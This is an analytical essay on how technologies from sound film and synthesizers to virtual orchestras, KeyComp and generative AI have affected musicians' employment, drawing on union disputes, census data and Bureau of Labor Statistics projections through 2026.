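The best-known virtual orchestra of this period was the Sinfonia, made by Realtime Music Solutions in New York. For each production, musicians built the parts from a database of recorded notes, choosing how loudly each instrument played, how its notes began and how they connected. They adjusted the result with the composer or music director, and sometimes adapted it to the theatre's acoustics.

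The Sinfonia still needed an operator during performances. Singers hold notes for different lengths of time each night, and an ordinary recording can't adjust to them. The Sinfonia's operator read the score, watched the conductor and adjusted the tempo of all the recorded parts together. Jeff Lazarus, Realtime's chief executive, told The Christian Science Monitor that this person was "absolutely a musician playing in the band" and had to rehearse like everyone else (*Robo-music gives musicians the jitters*). *Rage Against the Machine*, a law journal article, reports that the operator also played the ordinary keyboard parts. It counts more than thirty productions that had used the machine, including national tours of *Annie* and *Miss Saigon*.

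The Opera Company of Brooklyn used a Sinfonia for performances of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and Local 802 protested. On 6 February 2004, the company signed a union contract that banned virtual orchestras. On 4 March, Realtime, which stood to lose customers, filed a charge against Local 802 with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labor law.

The charge relied on a rule against "hot cargo" agreements, in which a union gets an employer to stop doing business with another company. The rule is meant to keep outsiders out of labor disputes. But unions may make agreements to preserve work their members already do, even if a supplier loses sales. The NLRB's regional director found that the Brooklyn ban was such an agreement and dismissed the charge on 30 March. Realtime appealed and lost on 19 May. Allegro's *Federal NLRB Rules Against Realtime’s Machine*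 (2004) quotes the decision, which found that the agreement "had the primary and lawful objective of preserving bargaining unit work".

Allegro presented this as a ruling by the full board that made similar bans possible across the country. *Rage Against the Machine*, which argues that the decision was wrong, attributes it to the NLRB's General Counsel. If so, it was a refusal to prosecute and set no binding precedent. The opera company tried to get out of the contract, but a New York State labor board held it to the ban in July 2006, according to Allegro's *V.O. Machine Blows a Fuse* (2006).

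Several small New York theatres agreed to similar bans, including a ten-year ban at the Variety Arts. These decisions allowed a union to negotiate a ban but did not require any employer to accept one. AFM Local 802 complained that virtual orchestras were becoming increasingly common on non-union tours. The union could not bargain with the companies running these tours because they did not employ its members.

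### Would the shows have run without the machines?

Producers argue that cheaper music lets some shows run or tour when they otherwise could not, and for some theatres this is clearly true. The Venice Little Theatre, an amateur company in Florida with a tiny orchestra pit, uses software based on the Sinfonia for large musicals such as *Beauty and the Beast*. The theatre's backup plan is a piano, so the software has not taken work from a full orchestra.

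Commercial productions are harder to judge. In 2004 *Les Misérables*, which had employed more than 20 musicians, moved to a smaller London theatre whose pit had room for 11. Its producer, Cameron Mackintosh, used a Sinfonia to fill out the sound, the kind of change London musicians had feared in 1982. Lazarus says the show might have closed otherwise, and likes to think he created 11 jobs.

Whether he did depends on how likely the show was to close. Suppose it had employed 20 players and would have kept them all if it survived without the Sinfonia. With even odds of closing, the expected number of jobs without the Sinfonia is ten, so the 11 jobs with it are a gain of one. If the chance of closing was only 20 percent, the expected number is 16, and the Sinfonia meant five fewer jobs. It saved jobs on average only if the chance of closing was above 45 percent. Lazarus gives no evidence that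 this long-running hit was that likely to close. He also says that theatres have shrunk their pits to fit in more seats, so the lack of space is partly the owners' choice.

The argument is more plausible for tours with small margins. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times reported that many touring musicals stayed viable by using synthesizers in place of the usual house orchestra of 28. But if a tour carries ten players instead of 28, musicians have as much work as before only if there are 2.8 times as many performances. Producers sometimes mention opera companies that have closed, and Scientific American lists four, including New York City Opera. These closures show that opera is expensive, but not that a digital orchestra would have saved any of the companies.

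A Las Vegas production of *Spamalot* shows that a musical can have money for more players than its producers first budget for. On Broadway, the show had 17 musicians and a conductor. The Las Vegas version was to have eight, including the conductor, with recorded tracks to fill the gaps. According to AFM Local 802, the hotel's owner, Steve Wynn, thought the orchestra sounded too thin after the first preview and demanded six more players.

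### The minimums since 2023

The ten-year guarantee ended in 2013, but the minimum at the Broadway Theatre was still 19 musicians in 2023, when the musical *Here Lies Love* planned to use recorded music there. After protests, the producers kept the recorded tracks but agreed to hire 12 musicians, including three actors who already played instruments in the show (Playbill, *Broadway's Here Lies Love Changes Course, Is Now Hiring Live Union Musicians*). The minimum gave the union bargaining power, even though it didn't secure all 19 places.

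In 2025 the League proposed changes that would have weakened or eliminated the minimums and the extra pay for handling technology, according to AFM Local 802's *BROADWAY BARGAINING UPDATES* (2025). Musicians authorized a strike with a 98 percent vote. On the last day of talks, both sides dropped every proposal except those on wages and health contributions (Haines 2025, *‘The Show Almost Didn’t Go On’*). The minimums therefore stayed at 18 or 19 musicians in the large theatres and three in the smallest. The new contract runs until August 2028.

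This settlement added no terms on AI, which has been a subject of the union's talks on recording and film work. But the 1987 language, repeated in the 2011 contract, covers devices that "shall hereafter become known". That language would presumably let a producer use AI-generated string parts as long as the required number of musicians still played. Violinists could still lose work, since a producer could meet the minimum with guitarists and keyboard players. The minimum also does little for the orchestrators and copyists who prepare the music, because they do not count toward it.

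Australia has no such minimums. In April 2026 *The Lion King* returned to Sydney without its four string players, whom Disney had replaced with KeyComp, a German program. KeyComp lets one keyboard player control recordings of entire orchestral sections, much as the Sinfonia's operator did. The show had 17 musicians in Sydney in 2003 and now has 11, according to MusicRadar's *Honey, it’s shrunk the orchestra!*. In New York it plays at the Minskoff, where the minimum is 19. The union rule probably explains much of the difference, since the producer and the show are the same, though a limited season in Sydney may well have a tighter budget than an open-ended run on Broadway.

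MusicRadar also says that New York and Washington have banned KeyComp. The Broadway contract's clause on electronic music does not ban it, so a New York ban would have to come from a separate agreement. The minimum number of players already removes most of the reason to use the program there, unless a show employs more players than the contract requires.

James Steendam, a violinist who leads the musicians' section of Australia's entertainment union, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that he would probably have played in *The Lion King* if Disney had kept the strings. He said he was now largely unemployed, partly because of that decision. He estimated that cutting six musicians saves about £9,500 a week, a small sum for the highest-grossing musical in the world. He also said that musicians were earning about 25 percent less, after inflation, than in 2003, so accepting lower pay had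 not saved their jobs.

Software is only one reason theatre orchestras have lost players. Diana Tolmie, a woodwind player in Brisbane, also blames the fashion for musicals built from old pop songs, which need smaller bands. The musicians who remain often cover several parts, and Tolmie recently played seven instruments in one show. Steendam's union has asked the government of New South Wales to require minimum orchestras for productions that receive public money, according to Michael West Media's *Musicians vanishing from Australia’s major productions* (2026).

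## Sound film, records and the loss of cinema orchestras

Nearly all cinema musicians lost their jobs when films began to carry recorded music. Most cinema orchestras in Britain and the United States disappeared within about five years of 1928. This was the largest known loss of musicians' jobs to a machine. Broadway musicians lost jobs to synthesizers half a century later, but only a few at a time.

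Sound film changed the demand for players far more than the Novachord did, but a reference class limited to electronic instruments excludes it because a soundtrack is not an instrument. Leaving it out makes past disruption look milder than it was. A forecast that includes it has to allow for a segment losing most of its jobs within a few years.

### One performance for every cinema

Silent films had created most of these jobs. Cinemas hired anything from a lone pianist to a symphony-sized orchestra to accompany the pictures. According to *The Musicians and Petrillo*, Leiter's (1953) history of the American Federation of Musicians, the film industry increased the number of theatre musicians in the United States tenfold. By 1926 there were 22,000 of them. In Britain, cinemas provided at least 16,000 full-time jobs by 1928, an estimated 75 to 80 percent of all paid work for musicians.

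Before sound film, every cinema needed its own players, so musicians' work grew with the number of cinemas. In 1926 Warner Brothers introduced the Vitaphone, which played a disc in time with the film. A year later, Fox's Movietone carried the sound on the film itself. A studio orchestra could now record a score once, and every cinema that showed the film could use the recording. Musicians' work then depended on how many films the studios made, and opening a new cinema no longer created any.

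This kept players from benefiting from the productivity effect. Weekly attendance at American cinemas rose 80 percent, from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010). Cinemas were dismissing their orchestras during the same period.

Large cinemas could save a lot of money by replacing their orchestras with sound equipment. Leiter calculates that 15 players at $60 a week cost a cinema $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a house of about 3,000 seats cost at most $15,000. The wages saved would cover that in about 17 weeks, leaving aside running costs. A small cinema that employed two musicians at the same wage and paid $9,000 for its equipment would need about a year and a half to recover the money. Some small cinemas in Washington, D.C., could not afford to convert and closed.

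### Counting the losses

The best American count of musicians employed in theatres comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931), which used the federation's records of a 2 percent tax on its working members' pay. It counted 19,780 in the financial year 1928–29, 13,860 a year later and 9,795 the year after that. By 1934, Leiter writes, there were 4,100. Poleg's figure of about 7,200 jobs lost by 1930 therefore covers only part of the decline. The tax records leave out musicians outside the union, who included the great majority of small-town players, according to *Labor Troubles*, a history of film workers' disputes in this period.

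In Scotland, the Glasgow branch of the Musicians' Union knew of 70 musicians out of work and 14 cinemas with sound equipment in September 1929, Izod reports in *Screen Tests*. A year later, it counted 480 to 500 unemployed musicians, and all but 27 cinemas had converted to sound. By January 1931, about two dozen musicians were still playing, in no more than ten rural cinemas.

The union's national membership fell from about 20,000 in the late 1920s to 6,740 in 1936. The official unemployment count was much smaller than that fall. In Hansard (1931), the record of British parliamentary debates, the Minister of Labour, Margaret Bondfield, reports that 4,478 people were registered as wholly unemployed musicians in June 1931. She had no information on how many had lost their jobs to talking films. Her figure leaves out anyone who had found other work or stopped looking for a musical job, so it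 could easily be far smaller than the number of jobs lost.

A London report in New Zealand's Waipawa Mail (September 1928) predicted that sound films would put two-thirds of Britain's musicians out of work within two years. The union did lose two-thirds of its members, but over a longer period. The report also predicted that another 50,000 musicians would lose their jobs in America, more than twice the number working in theatres there.

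### Separating sound from the Depression

The Depression began in the middle of the conversion to sound and would have left musicians with less work anyway. In a second study, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) tried to separate the two causes by looking at Washington, D.C., which it believed the Depression had affected less than any other city of its size. Every cinema there had converted by the middle of 1930. The musicians kept their jobs until the union signed a new contract with the theatre owners that October, when most of them were let go at once. The table shows the number of permanent musicians in the city's segregated cinemas.

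| Cinemas | Musicians before | Musicians after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three large white cinemas with stage shows | 78 | 61 | 22 percent |
| 33 other white cinemas | 92 | 9 | 90 percent |
| 12 Black cinemas | 23 | 2 | 91 percent |

The three large cinemas still needed orchestras for their vaudeville acts. At the other cinemas, about nine in ten musicians lost their jobs. A fall in business would not have produced such a sharp difference between cinemas that still needed live music and those that did not.

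Projectionists are a useful comparison because they worked in the same buildings as the musicians. In the white cinemas, their number, including assistants, rose from 103 to 107, and their pay increased. At the main downtown cinemas without stage shows, licensed projectionists' basic wage rose from $65 to $85 a week. If the Depression had been the main cause of the musicians' job losses, projectionists should have lost jobs or pay too.

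Cinema musicians' jobs did not return when the economy recovered. Leiter reports that 4,000 American cinemas had once employed musicians, but only 458 did in 1950.

The Depression still made things worse by leading many theatre owners to drop vaudeville, along with the orchestras they had kept after sound film arrived. In Britain, the dismissal of cinema musicians added to unemployment that the Depression had already caused among entertainers, as Izod notes in *When Squawkies Became Talkies* (2020). The American union lost about 45,000 members between 1929 and 1934, roughly twice the number of people who had worked in theatres in 1926. Sound film therefore cannot directly explain most of that fall, but the two causes are often hard to separate in a particular case. A dance-band player might have kept working through the Depression if dismissed cinema players had not been competing for the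 same jobs.

### What became of the players

About a year after the Washington dismissals, the Bureau tried to trace 101 of the white musicians who had lost their jobs. Only 11 had found full-time work in music, mostly in hotels and restaurants. Another 19 had part-time work in music, 21 had moved into other occupations, 20 had left the city and 22 had no job. The Bureau could not trace the other eight.

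A few musicians were better off. One pianist had a sideline in advertising, and his wife said the business had grown by more than half since he stopped playing. More often the change was painful. An organist who had earned $62 a week became chief usher at $10, with another $15 for handling the theatre's advertising. He later became an assistant manager elsewhere at $40 and did not expect to return to music. A man who had played with the singer Chaliapin at the imperial opera in Petrograd put $5,000 into a music shop and was living off the capital.

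Little of this would have been visible from the union's membership in Washington. The Local had 748 members in good standing living in the city, but 305 had other occupations and played for extra money. Of the 443 who considered music their main source of income, 210 had permanent or temporary jobs as musicians. The others were out of work, taught, or played occasionally.

### Actors

Film historians have long believed that sound ended the careers of many silent stars. Hanssen (2019), in *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, tested this belief on nearly 10,000 actors who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940. Because acting careers often end suddenly without any new technology, he compared hazard rates (the likelihood that an actor still working would stop appearing in films) across the silent era, the transition and the sound era.

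Film actors' careers ended much more often during the transition to sound than in the silent era, for minor actors as well as stars. In Hanssen's data, the chance of a career ending in a given year was 30 to 50 percent lower in the silent era than during the transition, but only 10 percent lower in the sound era. If the only problem had been silent actors with unsuitable voices, the rate should have returned to its earlier level once they had left. Film acting seems to have become a less secure career, though the sound era in the data also includes the Depression.

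Yet feature films employed many more actors overall once they had sound, partly because sound increased the demand for films. Many of the jobs went to newcomers. Actors' Equity, the stage actors' union, counted 2,800 people the studios brought in for talking pictures. Extras did worse at first, because early talking films had fewer crowd scenes. *Labor Troubles* reports that extras' total earnings were $333,000 lower in 1928 than in 1927.

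Total employment rose for film actors and collapsed for cinema musicians, largely because one filmed performance by an actor already served every cinema, while musicians had played live in each one. Actors' work depended on how many films the studios made, and sound did not change that. Stage actors had suffered a similar loss earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 1,500 American theatres could house a touring play in 1917 but fewer than 500 could in 1927, before talking pictures arrived. Films were probably one of the main causes.

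### Who gained

The new work for musicians was in Hollywood, but Leiter puts it at only about 200 recording jobs, each paying $500 a week. In 1929 theatres still employed just over 19,000 musicians and paid them almost $1 million a week in total, or a little over $50 each. A studio player therefore earned nearly ten times as much as the average theatre player, but all the studio jobs together paid only about $100,000 a week.

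Hundreds of musicians travelled to Los Angeles hoping for film work, and some had to borrow money to get home. The federation let its Los Angeles Local bar newcomers from this work, which protected the members already there. One of those members, Edward Smith, had predicted in 1928 that talking pictures would "prove a boon to musicians".

Radio provided some work too. One Washington station paid local musicians $3,895 in 1929 and $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. But the Bureau could not tell whether the money went to musicians who had lost theatre jobs or to those who already had work. The union's president estimated that 500 to 600 musicians nationwide made a living from broadcasting, far fewer than the thousands who had lost theatre jobs.

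Projectionists lost some of their gains. Sound equipment became easier to operate, and when projectionists' contracts began to expire in 1930, those in New York accepted a 25 percent pay cut over two years.

### The American recording ban

Once a cinema could play recorded music, its musicians had little power to strike. At first the union won pay for idle players. In St. Louis, some musicians received a week's wages for playing about 90 seconds at each show. These arrangements ended as contracts expired, and in 1931 the federation's president, Joseph Weber, admitted that the union could no longer strike successfully. He had instead spent nearly $1 million on a publicity campaign against "canned music". More than three million people signed coupons in support, but it saved few jobs.

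The musicians who made recordings now had the most bargaining power. The St. Louis Local wanted them to stop, but Weber feared that the studios would offer them guaranteed salaries to leave the union. James Petrillo, who ran the Chicago Local, argued that a musician who made recordings was helping to destroy his own job, and he restricted recording in Chicago in 1937. According to Wald's *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry*, the restrictions cost local players an estimated $150,000 in wages and drove several record companies out of the city. Much of Wald's account comes from James Kraft's *Stage to Studio* (1996), a history of how recording, film and radio changed American musicians' work between 1890 and 1950.

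Petrillo became president of the federation in 1940. By then radio stations and jukeboxes were using records in place of live bands, and on 1 August 1942 he stopped all union members from recording. The war helped him because the companies could not move their sessions to Europe. Some singers, including Frank Sinatra, got around the ban by recording with vocal groups instead of bands. Decca settled in September 1943, and the other two major companies, RCA and Columbia, followed in November 1944.

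The companies agreed to pay the union a royalty on every record, starting at a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent disc, or 0.7 percent of the price. The money went into a fund, not to the players on the record, and the fund hired union musicians at standard rates to give free public concerts. A million copies of a 35-cent record would have brought in $2,500, enough to pay a band of 25 for ten concerts if each player earned $10 a concert.

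The fund created some live work, since few of its occasional concerts would have happened otherwise. But it did little to preserve the jobs that records were replacing, because the royalty on records was too small to give a bar owner a reason to replace the jukebox with a band. Recording musicians may have borne part of the cost, since the companies might otherwise have paid them more.

Congress passed laws in 1946 and 1947 that restricted such payments. Union members stopped recording again for most of 1948, until the companies agreed to pay the royalties into an independent trust fund. Membership grew from 147,000 to 232,000 between 1944 and 1948, but that is poor evidence that the fund worked, because musicians were coming home from the war and many members had other jobs.

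An earlier agreement in radio had done more to create regular jobs. In 1937, after Weber threatened to withdraw musicians from the networks, the networks' affiliated stations promised to spend another $1.5 million a year on live music. By May 1938, 131 stations that previously had no staff orchestra had hired one. As the two-year deal ran out, the Justice Department warned that forcing employers to hire unnecessary workers broke antitrust law, and the stations refused to renew the agreement.

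### British limits on records

In Britain the Musicians' Union tried to limit how many records the radio could play. After a court ruled in 1933 against a Bristol café that had played records without permission, the record companies EMI and Decca set up Phonographic Performance Ltd (PPL) to license such uses. According to Cloonan's *Getting the Needle*, PPL's agreements with the BBC capped the amount of recorded music it could broadcast, an allowance that became known as needletime. The union pressed PPL to keep needletime low, and the record companies listened because they feared a recording strike like the American one.

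When the BBC ran out of needletime, it often paid musicians to record special sessions in its studios. Cloonan thinks the union used the system "to some effect" to secure work, though he does not estimate how many jobs depended on it. The BBC also felt a duty to support the music profession and ran its own orchestras, so it would have hired many musicians anyway. Even so, needletime probably preserved more work for musicians than the American fund did, because it limited how much the BBC could play records, while the American royalty only made records slightly more expensive.

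The needletime limit was easiest to enforce while the BBC had no competition. Pirate stations began broadcasting in 1964 and mostly ignored it, playing as many pop records as they liked. Parliament outlawed them in 1967, but the commercial stations that opened in 1973 also pressed for more needletime.

PPL also paid the union every year for the public use of recordings featuring session players and other unnamed musicians, as Cloonan describes in *Musicians of the World Unite!* (2022). Record companies and some musicians believed that each performer should be free to sell these rights. The unions generally wanted to use them to protect musicians as a group, including those who never made a record.

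In 1988 the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, a government competition body, called needletime a restrictive practice and recommended ending it, and the government agreed. PPL could still charge stations for playing records, but it could no longer limit how many they played.

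## How many musicians there were and what they earned, 1970 to 2026

National statistics cover every kind of musician, including the church organists and wedding bands that rarely appear in histories of music technology. They can show whether the losses in studios and theatre pits were large enough to shrink the whole occupation.

The longest consistent American series comes from the censuses of 1970, 1980 and 1990. Over those twenty years synthesizers, drum machines and samplers went from rarities to ordinary equipment. Ellis and Beresford (1994) explain in *Trends in Artist Occupations* that the Census Bureau reclassified the 1970 answers to match the later definitions. The category, "musicians and composers", also includes singers and band directors.

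### Three censuses

The number of musicians almost stopped growing in the 1980s, according to *Artists Increase 54% in the 1980s* (1993), a research note from the US National Endowment for the Arts.

| Census | Musicians and composers | Growth over the decade | Share of the labor force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 99,533 | | 0.125 percent |
| 1980 | 140,556 | 41.2 percent | 0.136 percent |
| 1990 | 148,020 | 5.3 percent | 0.121 percent |

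The labor force as a whole grew by about 18 percent in the 1980s, more than three times as fast as the number of musicians. Among other performers, the number of actors and directors rose by 64 percent and the number of dancers by 66 percent, not far below their growth in the 1970s. So the cause of the slowdown among musicians was probably something particular to music. But slower growth was not unique to musicians. The number of architects also grew less than half as fast as in the 1970s, and samplers are an unlikely cause of that.

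### The missing 18,000

If musicians had kept their 1980 share of the labor force, 0.136 percent, there would have been about 166,000 of them in 1990, when the labor force was about 122.5 million. The census counted some 18,000 fewer, which is one measure of the slowdown.

The gap of 18,000 depends heavily on the starting year, so it is not a reliable count of the jobs that machines took. Musicians' share was unusually high in 1980. If they had only kept their 1970 share, there would have been about 153,000 of them in 1990, and the gap would be about 5,000. If their numbers had kept growing by 41 percent a decade, there would have been about 198,000, and the gap would be 50,000. There is no basis in the census for preferring one of these comparisons.

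Even a reliable gap would not measure how many jobs were lost. It includes people who might have become musicians in 1985 but trained as nurses instead, and it leaves out session players who lost their studio work but stayed in the occupation by playing at weddings. Machines could therefore have displaced far fewer than 18,000 players, or far more.

Several other explanations have nothing to do with synthesizers. The labor force grew quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because more women took jobs and the baby boom generation reached working age, as the National Endowment for the Arts' *Artists in the Workforce* (2008) points out. New workers in other occupations lowered musicians' share of the labor force without affecting musicians' bookings. Record companies also cut their releases sharply after 1978. Bars could hire a DJ instead of a band, and states raised the drinking age to 21 during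 the 1980s, which may have reduced bar bands' audiences.

*Artists in the Work Force* (Alper, Wassall and colleagues, 1996), a set of studies based mainly on the census, gives the number of musicians and composers working in two industries and each industry's share of the total. These figures let us estimate how many worked in all other industries.

| Industry of main job | 1980 | 1990 | Change |
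|---|---|---|---|
| Theatres and motion pictures | 68,468 | 62,614 | down 9 percent |
| Eating and drinking places | 11,558 | 9,769 | down 15 percent |
| All others | about 49,000 | about 67,000 | up by about a third |

The number of musicians fell in both of the industries most closely tied to commercial entertainment, but growth elsewhere more than made up for it, so the total rose slightly. Churches and other religious organizations were the largest of the other employers, with a quarter of all working musicians in 1990.

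Alper and colleagues suggest that the fall in the number of musicians working in theatres and motion pictures may reflect electronic substitutes for live performers, such as sampling, which is plausible, but they do not test it. This industry employed about half of all American musicians, so it must have included many bands and orchestras as well as film studios and theatre pits. Its number of musicians had also risen by 77 percent in the 1970s, and some of the later fall may have been the end of a boom.

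### Weeks of work and pay

If machines left musicians with less work, one might expect those who stayed in the profession to work fewer weeks or earn less. The table uses census figures reported by Alper and colleagues, with earnings converted to 1989 prices.

| | 1969 | 1979 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median earnings at the time | $2,958 | $5,561 | $9,900 |
| Median earnings in 1989 prices | $9,800 | $9,300 | $9,900 |
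| Mean earnings in 1989 prices | | $13,300 | $16,200 |
| Median weeks worked | | 42 | 48 |

The typical musician earned about as much in 1989 as in 1969, after inflation. Earnings fell a little in the 1970s, when the number of musicians grew fast, and recovered in the 1980s, when it hardly grew. Having fewer new competitors may have helped earnings recover.

Musicians worked more to achieve this recovery. Between 1979 and 1989, the median number of weeks they worked rose by 14 percent, and the share who usually worked part-time fell from 63 to 56 percent. Median earnings rose by only 6 percent, so an average week may have paid less than before. But Ellis and Beresford found that among musicians who worked full-time all year, pay rose after inflation by 11 percent for men and 27 percent for women. This group grew from 16 percent of musicians in 1979 to 24 percent in 1989.

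These figures are less reassuring than they look because the census combined earnings and weeks worked from every job a musician had. A union-based survey from 1980, which Alper and colleagues cite, found that 73 percent of musicians also had work outside the performing arts. About half got less than half of their income from performing, and a third performed on 50 days or fewer in the year. A violinist who lost her recording sessions and took a steady office job could easily have worked more weeks and earned more money. If the office job took up most of her hours, the census stopped counting her as a musician.

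The mean is higher than the median because a few musicians earn far more than the rest. The gap between the two grew from 43 percent in 1979 to 64 percent in 1989, so the best-paid musicians gained the most. Some of them may have gained from the machines. Jan Hammer, who used machines instead of studio players on *Miami Vice*, was in the same census category as those players, and his fees would have raised its mean.

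Alper and colleagues also see signs that work was becoming more concentrated, with employed musicians working more weeks and unemployed ones staying out of work longer. The share of unemployed musicians who had not worked for at least two years rose from 8 to 13 percent during the 1980s. But fewer musicians were unemployed in 1990 than in 1980, so the number of people in that group rose from roughly 900 to 1,100. The national unemployment figures therefore add little evidence for Shelly Palmer's story of producers who hired the same fifty players over and over.

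### How a loss can disappear

Median pay, like a headcount, can stay the same while well-paid work disappears. In a hypothetical town with 100 musicians, ten make $50,000 a year in studios and the other 90 make $8,000 each. Five of the studio players then leave music, and five beginners start playing in bars for $4,000 each. The town still has 100 musicians and their median pay is still $8,000, but their total pay has fallen 19 percent, from $1.22 million to $990,000.

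In this example mean pay falls along with the total, but the national mean rose in the 1980s. So the census shows no sign that American musicians as a whole lost well-paid work in that decade. It can't rule out heavy losses among session players, because gains for composers, touring stars or people with good second jobs could have hidden them.

Records that followed individual musicians would be far better evidence. The actors' unions had something close to this in their pension files, which show only members' earnings from acting. Alper and colleagues used them to follow the same people over time, and found that 18 percent of those with acting income in 1990 had none in 1992. The files also show how much the census can mislead. In 1992, 69 percent of actors with union earnings made less than $10,000 from acting, but only 24 percent of actors and directors in the 1990 census reported earning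 so little. Part of the difference is because the census figure includes directors, who have steadier work, and much of the rest is because it includes pay from day jobs.

The pension figures from the American Federation of Musicians cover only 1992 and give totals for each kind of work. They are useful for judging how large each kind was once the new machines were established.

| Work under union contracts, 1992 | Total pay | Musicians paid | Average |
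|---|---|---|---|
| Local engagements | $54.7 million | 24,415 | $2,239 |
| Local symphony orchestras | $42.2 million | 8,382 | $5,031 |
| Records | $32.5 million | 12,482 | $2,602 |
| Radio and television commercials | $30.5 million | not given | not given |
| Motion pictures | $21.1 million | 3,741 | $5,638 |
| New York City theatre | $16.3 million | 1,073 | $15,164 |
| Television films | $12.5 million | 3,773 | $3,318 |

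Records, commercials, films and television films together provided $97 million, or 36 percent of the $267 million that members earned under these contracts. Recording work was evidently still important a decade after the LM-1, but many musicians shared it, and on average it paid them too little to live on. New York theatre had the highest average earnings of any kind of work in the data. A similar table for 1978 would show which kinds of work had shrunk, and by how much.

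Union membership is a poor substitute for such a table because it includes so many part-time players. The federation had 232,000 members in 1948, far more than the number of musicians the census counted in 1990. Its pension records for 1992 covered 43,552 people with earnings, including some union officials. The British union's steady membership in the early 1980s is equally weak evidence.

### The count since 1990

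After 1990 the definitions change so often that the figures no longer form a single series.

| Year | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 148,020 | People whose main job was musician, singer, band director or composer |
| 2006 | about 196,000 | Jobs as a musician or singer, including second jobs |
| 2017 | 142,207 | People working as "musicians, singers, and related workers" |
| 2018 | 187,600 | Jobs as a musician or singer |
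| 2024 | 169,800 | Jobs as a musician or singer |
| 2025 | 170,400 | Jobs as a musician or singer |

The 2017 figure can't be compared directly with the rest of the table because, as the last column shows, it is a number of people, while the others are numbers of jobs. It comes from Data USA's *Musicians, singers, & related workers*, and the figures for 2006, 2018, 2024 and 2025 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Somebody who teaches school all week and plays in a club on Saturdays has a musician's job but is not a musician by main occupation. The figures therefore don't show that more than a quarter of musicians left the occupation between 2006 and 2017, or that 45,000 returned a year later.

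Such second jobs are common. The *National Employment Matrix, employment by industry, occupation, and percent distribution*, an official table, lists 96,049 jobs for self-employed musicians and singers in 2006, just under half of all jobs in the occupation. Of these, 27,498 were second jobs. A count of main jobs would have missed these second jobs, which made up 14 percent of all jobs in the occupation.

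The estimates for 2018 to 2025 are the easiest to compare with one another. They fell by 9 percent, and the entire fall had happened by 2024. The most obvious explanation is the pandemic, which closed venues and churches.

It is harder to say whether musicians make up a larger or smaller share of the workforce than in 1990, because the answer depends on whether second jobs are counted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts composers and conductors separately, and its *Music Directors and Composers* lists 51,100 jobs for them in 2025. Adding these to the musicians and singers makes 221,500 jobs. If the occupation had grown since 1990 at the same rate as the total number of workers or jobs in the economy, it would now have about 206,000, so by this count its share has risen. But if second jobs are still 14 percent of the total, leaving them out reduces the count to about 190,000, and the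 share has fallen.

### Why the employer survey is so much lower

The Bureau's survey of employers found 36,180 jobs for musicians and singers in May 2025, according to Wagedex's *Musicians and Singers Pay*, a page that republishes official wage data. This is much lower than any number in the table, and the usual explanation is that the survey leaves out the self-employed.

That explains only part of the difference. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile *Musicians and Singers* reports that 47 percent were self-employed in 2024, which leaves about 90,000 jobs with an employer. Most of the remaining gap seems to be in churches. The profile places 35 percent of the occupation, or about 59,000 jobs, in religious, civic and similar organizations, while the employer survey found fewer than 8,000 in religious organizations. The Bureau uses unemployment insurance records to choose employers for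 the survey, and American churches are largely exempt from that insurance, so the survey probably misses most of them.

This affects the official wage, which comes from the survey. The median for musicians and singers was $28.15 an hour in 2018, $42.45 in 2024 and $47.80 in 2025. It rose 70 percent in seven years, while consumer prices rose by less than a third. The increase does not show that musicians have become prosperous, because the figure leaves out nearly four in five of their jobs, including those of almost every freelance player. The median also rises if employers drop their worst-paid musicians and give nobody a raise. An hourly wage is a poor guide to income when the hours are few, and the Bureau publishes no annual wage for musicians because so many of them do not work all year.

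### The official projection to 2035

In August 2026 the Bureau published its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry*, a government-sponsored guide to occupations, describes the outlook for musicians and singers as "little or no change". Wagedex gives the projected increase as 0.3 percent, or about 600 jobs. The Bureau's previous projections, published a year earlier, showed an increase of 1,800 jobs by 2034. Both sets of projections show much slower growth for musicians and singers than for all occupations, for which the Bureau now projects 3.5 percent.

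The Bureau expects almost no growth in the occupation, but about 17,400 openings a year as people leave it. Over ten years, that is more openings than there are jobs. The number of musicians could therefore stay almost the same while most of the people change, and beginners could replace many better-paid players.

In its profile for 2024, the Bureau expects slow growth for reasons unrelated to machines. It thinks interest in live music will support demand, but falling attendance at classical concerts and declining participation in church activities may limit it. Religious and similar organizations provide more than twice as many jobs for musicians as the performing arts and spectator sports do, so declining church participation could easily affect the total number of jobs more than a new recording technology would.

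The flat projection doesn't support the view that AI will have little effect on musicians, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will change the economy at its usual pace. In the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau says its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advanced much faster than in the past. The projection is itself an outside view, with the past behavior of the American economy as its reference class.

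The Bureau also assumes full employment in 2035, so if AI raised output per worker by the same percentage in every industry, the economy would produce more but the projected number of jobs in each occupation would not change. AI affects the projections only if it raises productivity more in some industries or occupations than in others. The Bureau says it has no data for estimating such differences between industries. For occupations, it adjusts the projections "conservatively", where there is convincing evidence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*.

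The Bureau of Labor Statistics has made some of these adjustments in the arts. In an article on its 2024 to 2034 projections, it called arts, design, media and communication jobs "particularly susceptible" to productivity effects from generative AI. Its examples were graphic designers, translators, animators, technical writers and radio announcers. It did not mention musicians, but it said the examples were not exhaustive. In its 2026 release, the Bureau said only that generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in the wider group of arts, entertainment, sports and media occupations.

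In 2026 the Bureau also began to rate each occupation's exposure to AI as low, moderate, high or very high. The ratings combine three studies of what AI could do in principle with two based on how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* says that a rating is not a forecast of job losses. The ratings have a further problem for musicians, because most of the five studies concern language models and the three theoretical ones consider nothing more recent than mid-2023. A program that turns a sentence into a finished song would therefore barely affect musicians' rating, even if it replaced a lot of session work.

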